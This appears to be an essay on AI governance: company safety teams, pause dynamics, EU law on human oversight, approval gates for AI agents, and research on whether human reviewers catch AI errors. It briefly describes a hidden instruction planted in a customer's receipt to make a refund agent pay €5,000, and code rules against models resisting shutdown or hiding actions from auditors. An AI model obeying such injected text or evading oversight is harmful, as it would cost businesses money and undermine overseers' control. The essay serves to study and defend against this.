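In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and says the team still exists, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement who all report to Jain. The *Financial Times*, which has not withdrawn its report, said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The disagreement is mainly over whether these people still amount to a team.

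Specialists may do better work when they sit close to the engineers whose models they test. But if nobody outside management sees all of the work, a danger that combines two subjects is easier to miss. Under the new arrangement, OpenAI still slowed GPT-6 Astra in August and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September, so critics can't fairly say that the change ended the company's ability to stop.

The reorganisation matters more for the safety committee's independence. The committee gets most of its information from the staff who test the models, and management appears able to rearrange those staff as it likes. Neither OpenAI's denial nor Constantin's article mentions a decision by the committee. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to the committee. His background should make it easier for him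 to notice what a briefing leaves out.

### Refusals that nobody hears about

These episodes are a biased sample. If a board persuades managers to postpone a launch that nobody outside the company knew about, the public will probably never find out. OpenAI's committee, for example, keeps its proceedings confidential, so it could delay releases without outsiders knowing. Resignations and dismissals are much harder to hide, and companies have a reason to publicise restraint that makes them look responsible. The sample also omits cases where a board approved a dangerous product and nobody noticed because it hadn't caused harm.

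The cases therefore can't show how often boards succeed, but they do show that a company can ignore an advisory vote and that directors may be unable to use their legal powers. In none of them is there public evidence that a board with binding powers stopped a particular product against management's wishes. Employees had more visible influence than boards. They helped end Google's council, forced OpenAI's directors to take Altman back, and raised the concerns that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. But employees can push for less caution as well as more, and many own shares in the company.

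### Whether restraint helps competitors

A board that could refuse a release would still have to consider what rivals might do next. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes the new policy's argument that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, because the least careful company would then set the pace.

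This argument holds only if rivals are close enough to take advantage of a pause and less careful than the company that pauses. If they are equally careful, some customers switch suppliers and the public is no worse off. The pause must also last long enough to matter, and OpenAI's delay of about four weeks is weak evidence about what would happen over a year. Any company, including the least careful, can make this argument about its rivals.

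OpenAI's restraint did not lead Anthropic, its closest rival, to hold back too. A week after OpenAI's first announcement about Astra, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the two companies might release models on different schedules just as both prepared to go public. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but investors in both companies could have seen which one had not slowed down.

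OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the 2025 changes to the framework.

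The last condition keeps OpenAI's safeguards from being the weakest in the market, but how low they may go still depends partly on the company with the weakest safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a rival at 50. The condition would let OpenAI drop to 51. A rival that had adopted the same rule could not use it to go below 50, because its safeguards would already be the weaker of the two. But if the rival had no such rule, it could drop to 30, and OpenAI could then drop to 31 unless another condition prevented it.

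### Whether companies could slow down together

If a company that stops alone would fall behind its competitors, the obvious remedy is for all of them to accept the same limit. Axios reports that Anthropic called for a global pause in AI development in June 2026. Beaumont reports that by late September OpenAI's Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. These calls don't commit any company to act until the companies agree on what has to stop and when.

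Barez told the Science Media Centre that there was real momentum for an agreement among frontier developers, but that they still had to work out how to coordinate a pause and how to use it. He also wanted outside evaluators to test the models, and he wanted to prevent companies from taking control of the rules for their own benefit.

A shared limit would need a definition that every company applied the same way. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to attacks on "many" well-protected systems, so two companies could test the same model and reach different answers. Companies would also have to keep agreeing on new tests, because tests go out of date. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The company then built a newer version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws because it was concerned about contamination,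 where a model's training data includes the test material.

Companies that agreed to a limit would also need an outsider to check the results, because a company that secretly exceeded it would gain an advantage over those that respected it. Competition law is another obstacle, because authorities may be suspicious when the largest companies in a market agree to hold back their products. A government could deal with both problems by setting the limit itself, or by authorising the agreement and sending its own inspectors. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield, another of the academics who commented on GPT-6.1 Astra, complained that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less changes, and wanted governments to lead instead.

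## The case for keeping a human in the loop

Regulators and boards mostly judge a product as a whole. Even if both approve a hiring tool after careful study, it will score thousands of applications that neither will see. Supporters of human oversight want a person involved in those individual decisions, or at least the most serious ones, with the power to change the result.

### What a person can add

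Designers test a system under the conditions they expect, but a person overseeing it may notice when conditions are different. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He reported a false alarm. The satellites had in fact registered sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov could correct the system because he had information it didn't use and a few minutes to think. A recruiter who sees only a score and has ten seconds per applicant is much less able to do so.

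A person can also consider circumstances that a general rule leaves out. When the pandemic closed British schools in 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that set grades partly from each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A strong student at a school with weak past results could lose a university place because of earlier students' results. The government soon went back to teachers' grades, which took more account of individual students but were generous on average and less consistent.

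Some mistakes are also much easier to prevent than to repair. Holding a suspicious bank transfer for an hour annoys the customer, but they may never recover money sent to a thief. A person reviewing the transfer can therefore halt it without being sure it is fraudulent, as long as their doubt justifies the delay.

Finally, someone who approves a decision can answer for it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues (2021) want regulators to make named people in financial companies personally responsible for their AI, so that nobody can escape liability by calling the system a "black box". They would also require companies to investigate a system before adopting it, be able to explain it, and set up a committee to review it. Their "human in the loop" is often a manager who answers for the whole system, not necessarily a clerk who checks each loan.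 This fits Bovens's idea of accountability well, because the manager has to answer to a regulator.

### Better decisions, or a decision people are owed

Supporters of human oversight often argue both that human review leads to better decisions and that people are owed a decision by another human when a lot is at stake for them.

Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants, and adding a tired recruiter raises that to 7%. Anyone who wanted the recruiter only for better results should now remove her. Someone who thinks applicants are owed a human decision can still argue for keeping her, though that would be hard to defend if the error rate with her rose to 30%.

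In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) find three reasons for human oversight in the literature: it can correct errors and bias, it keeps a morally responsible person in charge, and it allows for empathy. Correcting errors is valuable because of its results, and researchers can test whether reviewers do it. Responsibility has more to do with what people are owed. Empathy matters for both reasons. For example, a teacher who learns that a struggling student looks after her siblings can extend a deadline, which is probably a better decision and also treats the student as a person with a life outside school.

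The argument that people are owed a human decision depends on a person's ability to understand an applicant's reasons, change the decision in response and feel ashamed of a bad one. If software processes her appeal, no person has considered it.

Sceptics can reply that human institutions often treat people with no consideration, and that many applicants would prefer an accurate algorithm to a prejudiced recruiter. This is a good objection to requiring a human decision in every case, but a weaker objection to a right to reach a person on request, because applicants who are content with the algorithm don't have to use that right.

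The two claims also favour different designs. If the employer checks a random 5% of rejections, it may discover a fault that affects everyone, but an applicant outside the sample gets no review. A right of appeal helps that applicant but may miss a fault that nobody complains about.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the 2010s. They worried that a soldier who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts him is in the loop but has little control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions for meaningful control. It derives them by adapting a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people control their conduct when the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own.

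The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. If those reasons or facts changed, the system's behaviour should change too. An employer wants people who can do the job, but a tool that marks down a CV for a two-year gap because few past employees had one isn't responding to that reason, even if a recruiter confirms its rejections.

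The *tracing* condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and how it may affect others, and must recognise that others may justifiably blame them for its effects. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink before driving. In the hiring case, the recruiter may not understand the tool, and the engineers who do understand it may not know how the employer uses it. If so, none of the many people involved meets the condition.

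On this account, putting a person in the loop is not enough for meaningful control and isn't always necessary. A driverless car could meet both conditions without anyone approving each turn. The account also suggests a way to avoid Matthias's responsibility gap, in which nobody has enough control to deserve blame. A company should not deploy a system until it can find someone who meets the tracing condition.

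The tracking condition is harder to apply. The employer may care most about speed and the applicant about fairness, so somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant. Engineers also can't tell which reasons a large neural network responds to by looking inside it. But they can change a fact that should make no difference, such as the gap in the CV, and see whether the score changes. An auditor could also ask the employer to name the person who understands the tool, and then question that person.

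### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with similar problems as a matter of product design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
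- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system can build human oversight measures into it or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, and the deployer must appoint competent people to oversee it. The oversight required depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so Article 14 doesn't oblige an employer to have a person approve every rejection. A hiring tool that sent rejections automatically might comply once the duties begin in December 2027, if a trained recruiter could monitor it, reverse its decisions and stop it.

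The Act's stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so Article 14 mostly reflects the claim that oversight improves results. Corrêa and colleagues point out that it doesn't mention protecting human autonomy, which other EU documents had given as a reason for oversight. They also complain that the Act doesn't specify how long oversight should last and gives too little detail on how an organisation should arrange it.

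Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system compares people's faces or other features with a database, usually from a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person misses 10% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 1%. But if both see the same blurred photograph and the same high confidence score, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the share that both miss could be much closer to 10%.

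EU or national law can lift the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where legislators consider it disproportionate. This large exception is hard to reconcile with the reason for the rule, because a false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR comes closer to the idea that people are owed a human decision. It gives them the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

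The word "solely" seems to let a company easily avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm" on every result. A related problem arose in a German case involving SCHUFA, a credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had reached the figure. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

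The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against SCHUFA's interpretation on 7 December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the lender couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen and the agency could deny having made a decision.

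Under the ruling, if the employer draws strongly on the tool's scores when rejecting the job applicant, the tool's developer may be making automated decisions too, depending on how the two companies divide the work. The developer could no longer assume that having a recruiter at the end of the process protected it from Article 22.

The Court did not say how much reliance is too much. A recruiter who follows the score in 199 cases out of 200 probably draws strongly on it, and one who departs from it in a third of cases probably doesn't. Many real arrangements will fall between the two. Police in Durham, in northern England, used a tool called HART from 2017 to estimate the risk that suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool, according to the EDPS. The EDPS advises organisations to presume that a process is automated wherever staff rely heavily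 on a system's recommendations. This is practical advice, not a legal interpretation, but an organisation that follows it is less likely to assume that a person who signed off on a decision also reviewed it.

### Five designs, from advice to a stop button

A company that wants human oversight has to decide how much the system can do before a person must act. The five designs below are ordered roughly from least to most autonomous.

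| Design | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Recommends an action | Decides, then carries out the action |
| Approval of each action | Prepares every action | Approves or refuses each one beforehand |
| Approval above a risk threshold | Completes low-risk actions by itself | Approves or refuses the others beforehand |
| Review of samples | Completes every action | Checks some of them afterwards |
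| Supervision with a stop control | Acts continuously | Watches, and can halt the system |

Approving an AI's decision can be very different in practice from considering its advice, even if the two sound similar. A doctor who reads an AI's suggestion still has to write the prescription, and may reconsider while writing it. If the prescription is already written and the doctor only has to click to approve it, disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing.

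How well a risk threshold for human review works depends largely on who measures the risk. If the model rates its own actions, it may misjudge a payment and also rate it as safe, so no person will review it. A fixed rule, such as a limit on the amount, is cruder but doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

Random sampling catches common faults but often misses rare ones. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, a random sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of including at least one case, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. A disaster that happens once in 50,000 decisions will probably not appear in either sample.

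A stop control limits damage only if someone notices the problem quickly and knows what to stop. In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The company lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Staff were at work throughout, but they had to find the fault while losses grew.

### Which of a refund agent's actions to gate

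Most companies will need a mixture of these designs. An online shop, for example, might receive 2,000 refund requests a day and handle them with an AI agent, a system that can use software tools as well as write text. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, pays or refuses refunds and can close accounts. If employees spent three minutes approving each refund decision, the approvals would take 100 hours of work a day, and the agent would save the shop little.

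The shop could instead put gates in front of certain actions, so that the agent has to wait for a person's approval. Looking only at money, a review is worthwhile when

*e* × *c* × *L* > *r*

where *e* is the chance that the agent's proposed action is wrong, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, *L* is the loss if nobody does, and *r* is the cost of the review. Suppose the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer catches 70% of mistakes and each review costs €1.50. Reviewing a €40 refund prevents an average loss of €0.56, which is less than the review costs. For a €600 refund the figure is €8.40. The two sides are equal at about €107, so the shop might let the agent pay up to €100 by itself.

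Fraudsters would soon discover the threshold and split a €900 claim into nine claims of €100. The shop therefore needs to limit the total each customer can receive in a month. It also needs to limit the agent's total payments, because a fault that repeats across 1,000 refunds of €40 costs €40,000 without any single refund reaching the threshold. If the agent exceeds its usual hourly total, the payment system should pause it until someone has checked the refunds.

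The shop should require human approval for any refund to a new bank account, whatever the amount, because thieves often ask for these refunds and the money is hard to recover. It should also require approval before the agent closes an account or accuses someone of fraud. The agent doesn't need to raise its own limits or delete its logs, so it shouldn't be able to do either, even with approval.

If *L* covers only the shop's losses, the formula will lead the shop to check refunds that were too generous and overlook customers whom the agent wrongly turned away. The shop could count the customer's loss as well, but letting most refusals go out immediately will still be cheaper. It should then check a sample of them and let any customer reach an employee with the authority to reverse the decision.

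Wrong messages can also be costly if customers rely on them. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. A shop can hardly approve every message, but it can restrict the agent to the published refund policy and keep a record of the agent's messages.

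The law leaves most of these choices to the shop. The AI Act doesn't list refunds as a high-risk use, and a dispute over €40 would rarely be significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, though closing an account that somebody depends on for a living might be.

### Microsoft's draft code and the insider comparison

Software companies have started to write their own rules for agents. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house MAI models and opened a six-week consultation. The draft's overriding objective is that "humans must retain meaningful control over AI" (quoted in Tilo, 2026, *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*).

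Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, reports that under Microsoft's code, models must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide their actions from human auditors. A model working autonomously needs an agreed stopping condition and may not continue past it without new authorisation. It should have no more access than the task requires, and must show people any lasting change before making it. If it can finish a task only by seriously violating the code, it must fail the task.

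An important rule for the refund agent is that text in files, web pages and messages from other AI systems carries no authority by default. If a customer attached a receipt containing a hidden instruction to pay €5,000, the model should treat the instruction as part of the receipt, not as an order from the shop.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct is so far a statement of intentions. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft was not yet using the draft to train models and planned a revised version for 2027 and beyond. The draft doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, and it doesn't change anyone's legal duties. Hennis advises companies that deploy the models to treat the code as evidence, not as a control. They can test whether a model stops when it should, but they can't assume it will stop just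 because the code requires it. Microsoft's separate terms for customers, the *AI code of conduct*, require them to put strong technical controls on their applications' decisions and actions.

Microsoft's chief executive makes a stronger argument for controls of this kind in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). Engineers can trace an ordinary program's behaviour to particular lines of code but can't do the same for a frontier model, yet companies give these models sensitive data and let them take important actions. Nadella proposes that companies treat every model as they would a powerful employee, who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control without being malicious. He says they should "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

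In practice, keeping a human in the loop means putting the controls outside the model. Nadella cites a 1970s principle of information security, that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. He also wants tamper-proof records that people can read, and an authorised person who can pause or shut down a model during a task. Models can help check each other, but he warns that a company relying on this alone may end up with one opaque system monitoring another.

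In the refund example, the payment system should enforce the €100 limit by rejecting anything larger unless an employee approves it. A clever customer may talk the agent out of a limit that exists only in its instructions, but persuading the agent won't override the payment system. In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Neely (2026) argues that ability and authority are separate questions for people too, which is why a brilliant analyst at a bank doesn't get signing rights on the treasury account.

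Microsoft sells security and identity software, so it would profit if companies took this advice. The advice is still sound, but the comparison with employees has limits. The risk of losing a job or going to prison can deter an employee from stealing, but a company can't deter a model in the same way. Thousands of copies of a faulty model may also be running at once. Companies therefore have more reason to restrict a model's permissions in advance than an employee's.

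### Whether gates cost too much speed

Businesses buy agents largely because they work fast, and every approval gate makes them wait. Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, whom the EDPS quotes, warn that a badly designed combination of people and machines can give the worst of both, in which "human slowness roadblocks algorithmic speed". An agent that needs 60 actions to complete a task, at five seconds each, finishes in five minutes by itself. If a person must approve every action and takes four minutes on average to respond, the same task takes more than four hours. A company whose competitors use no gates would find that delay hard to accept, and its employees would probably start approving actions without reading them.

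Supporters of gates can answer that few of those 60 actions need one. The agent can search, calculate and write drafts freely, because someone can discard the results. If only two actions are irreversible, such as sending a payment and deleting a file, gating just those two would bring the total to 13 minutes. The company would keep most of the speed, and a person would still check the actions that can't be undone.

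This reply is convincing for refunds and much other office work if the company can tell which actions are irreversible, which is sometimes hard. It can't undo sending an email or disclosing a customer's address to a stranger. Reversible actions can also become permanent if nobody notices them in time. For example, a company that overwrites its backups every 30 days can't use them to restore a file if it discovers the deletion on day 31. Actions that are harmless separately may also be dangerous together, as when an agent reads a confidential file and then opens a public web page where it can post. A company that wants few gates therefore has to restrict combinations of permissions as well as single actions.

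In some work, even one approval step would take too long. Buckley and colleagues cite a European Central Bank estimate that algorithms already placed around 70% of orders in some markets, and nobody could approve each order in time. EU financial rules instead require firms that trade by algorithm to set limits on orders before they reach the market, and to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. In cyber defence, an attacker may copy a company's data while an employee is still reading the request for approval. The company could let its agent disconnect a suspicious computer immediately, since somebody can reverse that within minutes, but require a person's approval before the agent erases it.

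## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Suppose a company's AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 of them (2%) wrong. A human reviewer checks every decision and catches 40% of the errors, leaving 120, but also wrongly overturns 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, adding 98 new errors. The total is now 218, which is 18 more than without the reviewer. At three minutes a case, the company also pays for 500 hours of review.

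A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer spoils. With *e* at 2% and *f* at 1%, the two sides are equal when *c* is 49%. A reviewer who caught 70% of the errors would leave 158, which is 42 fewer than the AI alone, at a cost of about 12 hours for each error avoided.

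As an AI improves, the share of its errors that a reviewer must catch to break even rises quickly. A reviewer who wrongly changes 1% of the AI's correct decisions must catch 9% of its errors if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 99% if it is wrong 1% of the time. If the AI's error rate is below about 1%, this reviewer would not reduce the total number of errors even by catching every one the AI makes.

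The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. A bank might willingly delay 98 honest payments to stop 80 thefts. Anyone relying on a reviewer still needs a rough estimate of *c* and *f*, but laws that require human oversight rarely require anyone to measure them.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that a person must have discretion over the decision, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none of the seven defines the term precisely. Green argues that the policies share an untested assumption that people can provide the oversight required, when most research suggests that they can't do so reliably.

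Much of that research concerns automation bias, in which people either fail to act because a system raised no alarm (an error of omission) or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong (an error of commission). For example, police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the actual rate. Training can reduce automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations of the AI's reasoning can make people trust wrong advice more.

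People also reject good advice. Green cites evidence that judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release defendants before trial, and that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. However, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found both problems in the same group of people. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train random forests, models that combine many simple decision trees. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured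 men and Germans, while a "fair" version used neither characteristic.

In summer 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Germany and Italy chose between pairs of these applicants. Some decided alone, and others saw advice from one of the two versions. They earned more if an applicant they chose performed well, so they had a reason to take good advice.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, those who used the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those who used the discriminatory AI favoured men. But the professionals didn't follow either version closely. Even when an applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

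Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. But the discriminatory advice still changed who got chosen, so a manager can't conclude that recruiters are supervising a tool well just because they disagree with it almost half the time. The task was artificial, since few employers hire people for their speed at adding up, and each participant saw only 12 pairs. The researchers also told participants which version could lead them to discriminate, a warning that real recruiters may never get.

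### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper compared the combination with whichever did better alone, using Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results.

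On average, people working with an AI did worse than the stronger of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). An organisation that cared only about the measured results would therefore have done better, on average, to use whichever was stronger.

The average includes both a gain of 0.46 from combining people and AI where the people were better, and a loss of 0.54 where the AI was better. In one set of experiments with the same design, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55% for people, 73% for the AI and 69% for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

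The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. Approving or refusing an AI's decision is this kind of task. On tasks that involved creating text, images and other content, combinations gained an average of 0.19, though the true figure could be zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

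Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, attribute much of this poor result to the design of the experiments. They went back to the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. The typical study was also a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

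The human-AI combination gained 0.30 where people got both explanations and feedback, but lost 0.31 where they got explanations alone. Berger and colleagues rightly call their evidence tentative. The range of plausible values for the gain includes zero. Also, no study gave feedback to some participants but not others, so something else about those ten studies may explain the difference.

Many real reviewers also work without feedback. A recruiter who rejects an applicant never learns how well that person would have done the job, and a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether they would have returned for trial. Experiments without feedback therefore probably reflect fairly well the conditions many reviewers work under now, though they may not show what reviewers could achieve with feedback.

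### Giving people only the doubtful cases

People could review only the cases in which the AI is unsure. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where the task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences from an AI's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker got 87.7% right by itself. When people judged the 280 sentences on which it was least confident, by majority vote, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

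It rose further, to 91.3%, when people could also see the search results and quotations that the fact-checker had found. Of the nine kinds of assistance the researchers tried, only this one helped people when the AI was right without making them do worse when it was wrong. When people saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence, they relied on it too much.

By a later round, however, the raters had more practice, and their accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The search results and quotations no longer improved their work, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made it worse. A company that tests its review screen only once may end up with one that worsens the work of its most experienced staff.

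A wider test was less encouraging. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions on general knowledge, long documents, factual accuracy and deception. They left out one group that was too easy for the AI, used part of the rest to set rules for dividing the work between people and the AI, and tested those rules on the remaining 952 questions. The AI alone scored 68.9%, a majority vote of people scored 49.9%, and the best combination of the two scored 69.3%.

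That gain amounts to about four questions, and the researchers calculate that their study had only a 5% chance of detecting an effect so small. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect division of questions between people and the AI could have reached about 78% accuracy. Those questions were hard to identify because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

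Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement came on questions that the AI had answered correctly. On the questions it had got wrong, which are the ones a reviewer is meant to catch, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

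### Whether stronger models would change the result

None of these experiments tested the most capable models of late 2026. The Joint Research Centre used random forests, and the experiments in the meta-analysis date from before most people had used a modern chatbot at work. Jain and colleagues built their own fact-checker to judge answers from Google's Gemini. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, a small model much older than GPT-6 Astra.

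A stronger model would probably make the average reviewer less useful. It would make fewer errors, so a reviewer would have to catch a larger share of them to break even. It would also outperform people at more tasks, and human-AI combinations did worst on such tasks in the meta-analysis. The remaining errors might also be harder for a person to see.

Expert reviewers could do much better than the members of the public Jain and Xu recruited online. People may also keep an advantage in noticing when an AI is deceiving them. On one of the deception tests, people scored 83.3% and GPT-5-mini scored 81.7%. People were also better at noticing social engineering, in which someone manipulates others into helping them. But the test had only 60 questions, and the overall scores differed by one answer.

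Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, show mathematically that a better AI model improves the joint result if people judge its ability accurately, because they can safely spend less effort on each case and complete more of them. If people overrate the model, they cut their effort too far, and a better model can lead to worse results over some range. This finding is theoretical, not experimental, but it gives companies a reason not to assume that an upgrade will improve a process that includes people.

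### Why vigilance costs more as errors become rarer

People are bad at finding things that rarely appear. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that volunteers searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did.

Employers struggle to get people to check AI output carefully because checking takes effort and rarely makes a visible difference. In work summarised by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon describe a "human-AI contracting paradox", in which an organisation must pay more to keep people attentive as the AI becomes more reliable. The organisation may then sensibly give up on review, delay adopting the AI, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

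Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version, and a simple case shows how it works. Suppose a reviewer who gives a case attention *a*, on a scale from 0 to 1, catches that share of the AI's errors, at an effort cost of *a*² euros. The company can't observe attention, so it pays a bonus *R* whenever the final decision is correct. If the AI is wrong with probability *p*, attention *a* raises the expected bonus by *p* × *a* × *R*, and the reviewer does best by choosing *a* = *pR*/2. To get half attention, the company must set *R* at 1/*p*, which is €50 a case when the AI is wrong 2% of the time and €500 when it is wrong 0.2% of the time.

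Yin and colleagues show that no bonus based only on whether the final decisions are correct can avoid the problem, however it is designed. Their proof assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, and that the employer can't fine them. Many people also check carefully out of pride or because they could lose a licence. According to the Wharton summary, however, professional norms alone don't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

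Neither theory involved testing an AI model, but some evidence comes from people at work. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 CVs, and a randomly selected group of the recruiters received an algorithm's recommendations. Dell'Acqua concludes that people are more likely to let the AI do the work when its advice is too good, and that people and AI together may sometimes get the best results with a worse AI. Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality advice, but did worse than inexperienced ones when the advice was better.

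Deliberately buying a worse AI would be hard to justify to the people it misjudged. The Wharton summary suggests a more practical alternative, an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person's presence likewise protects the system and the company that built it.

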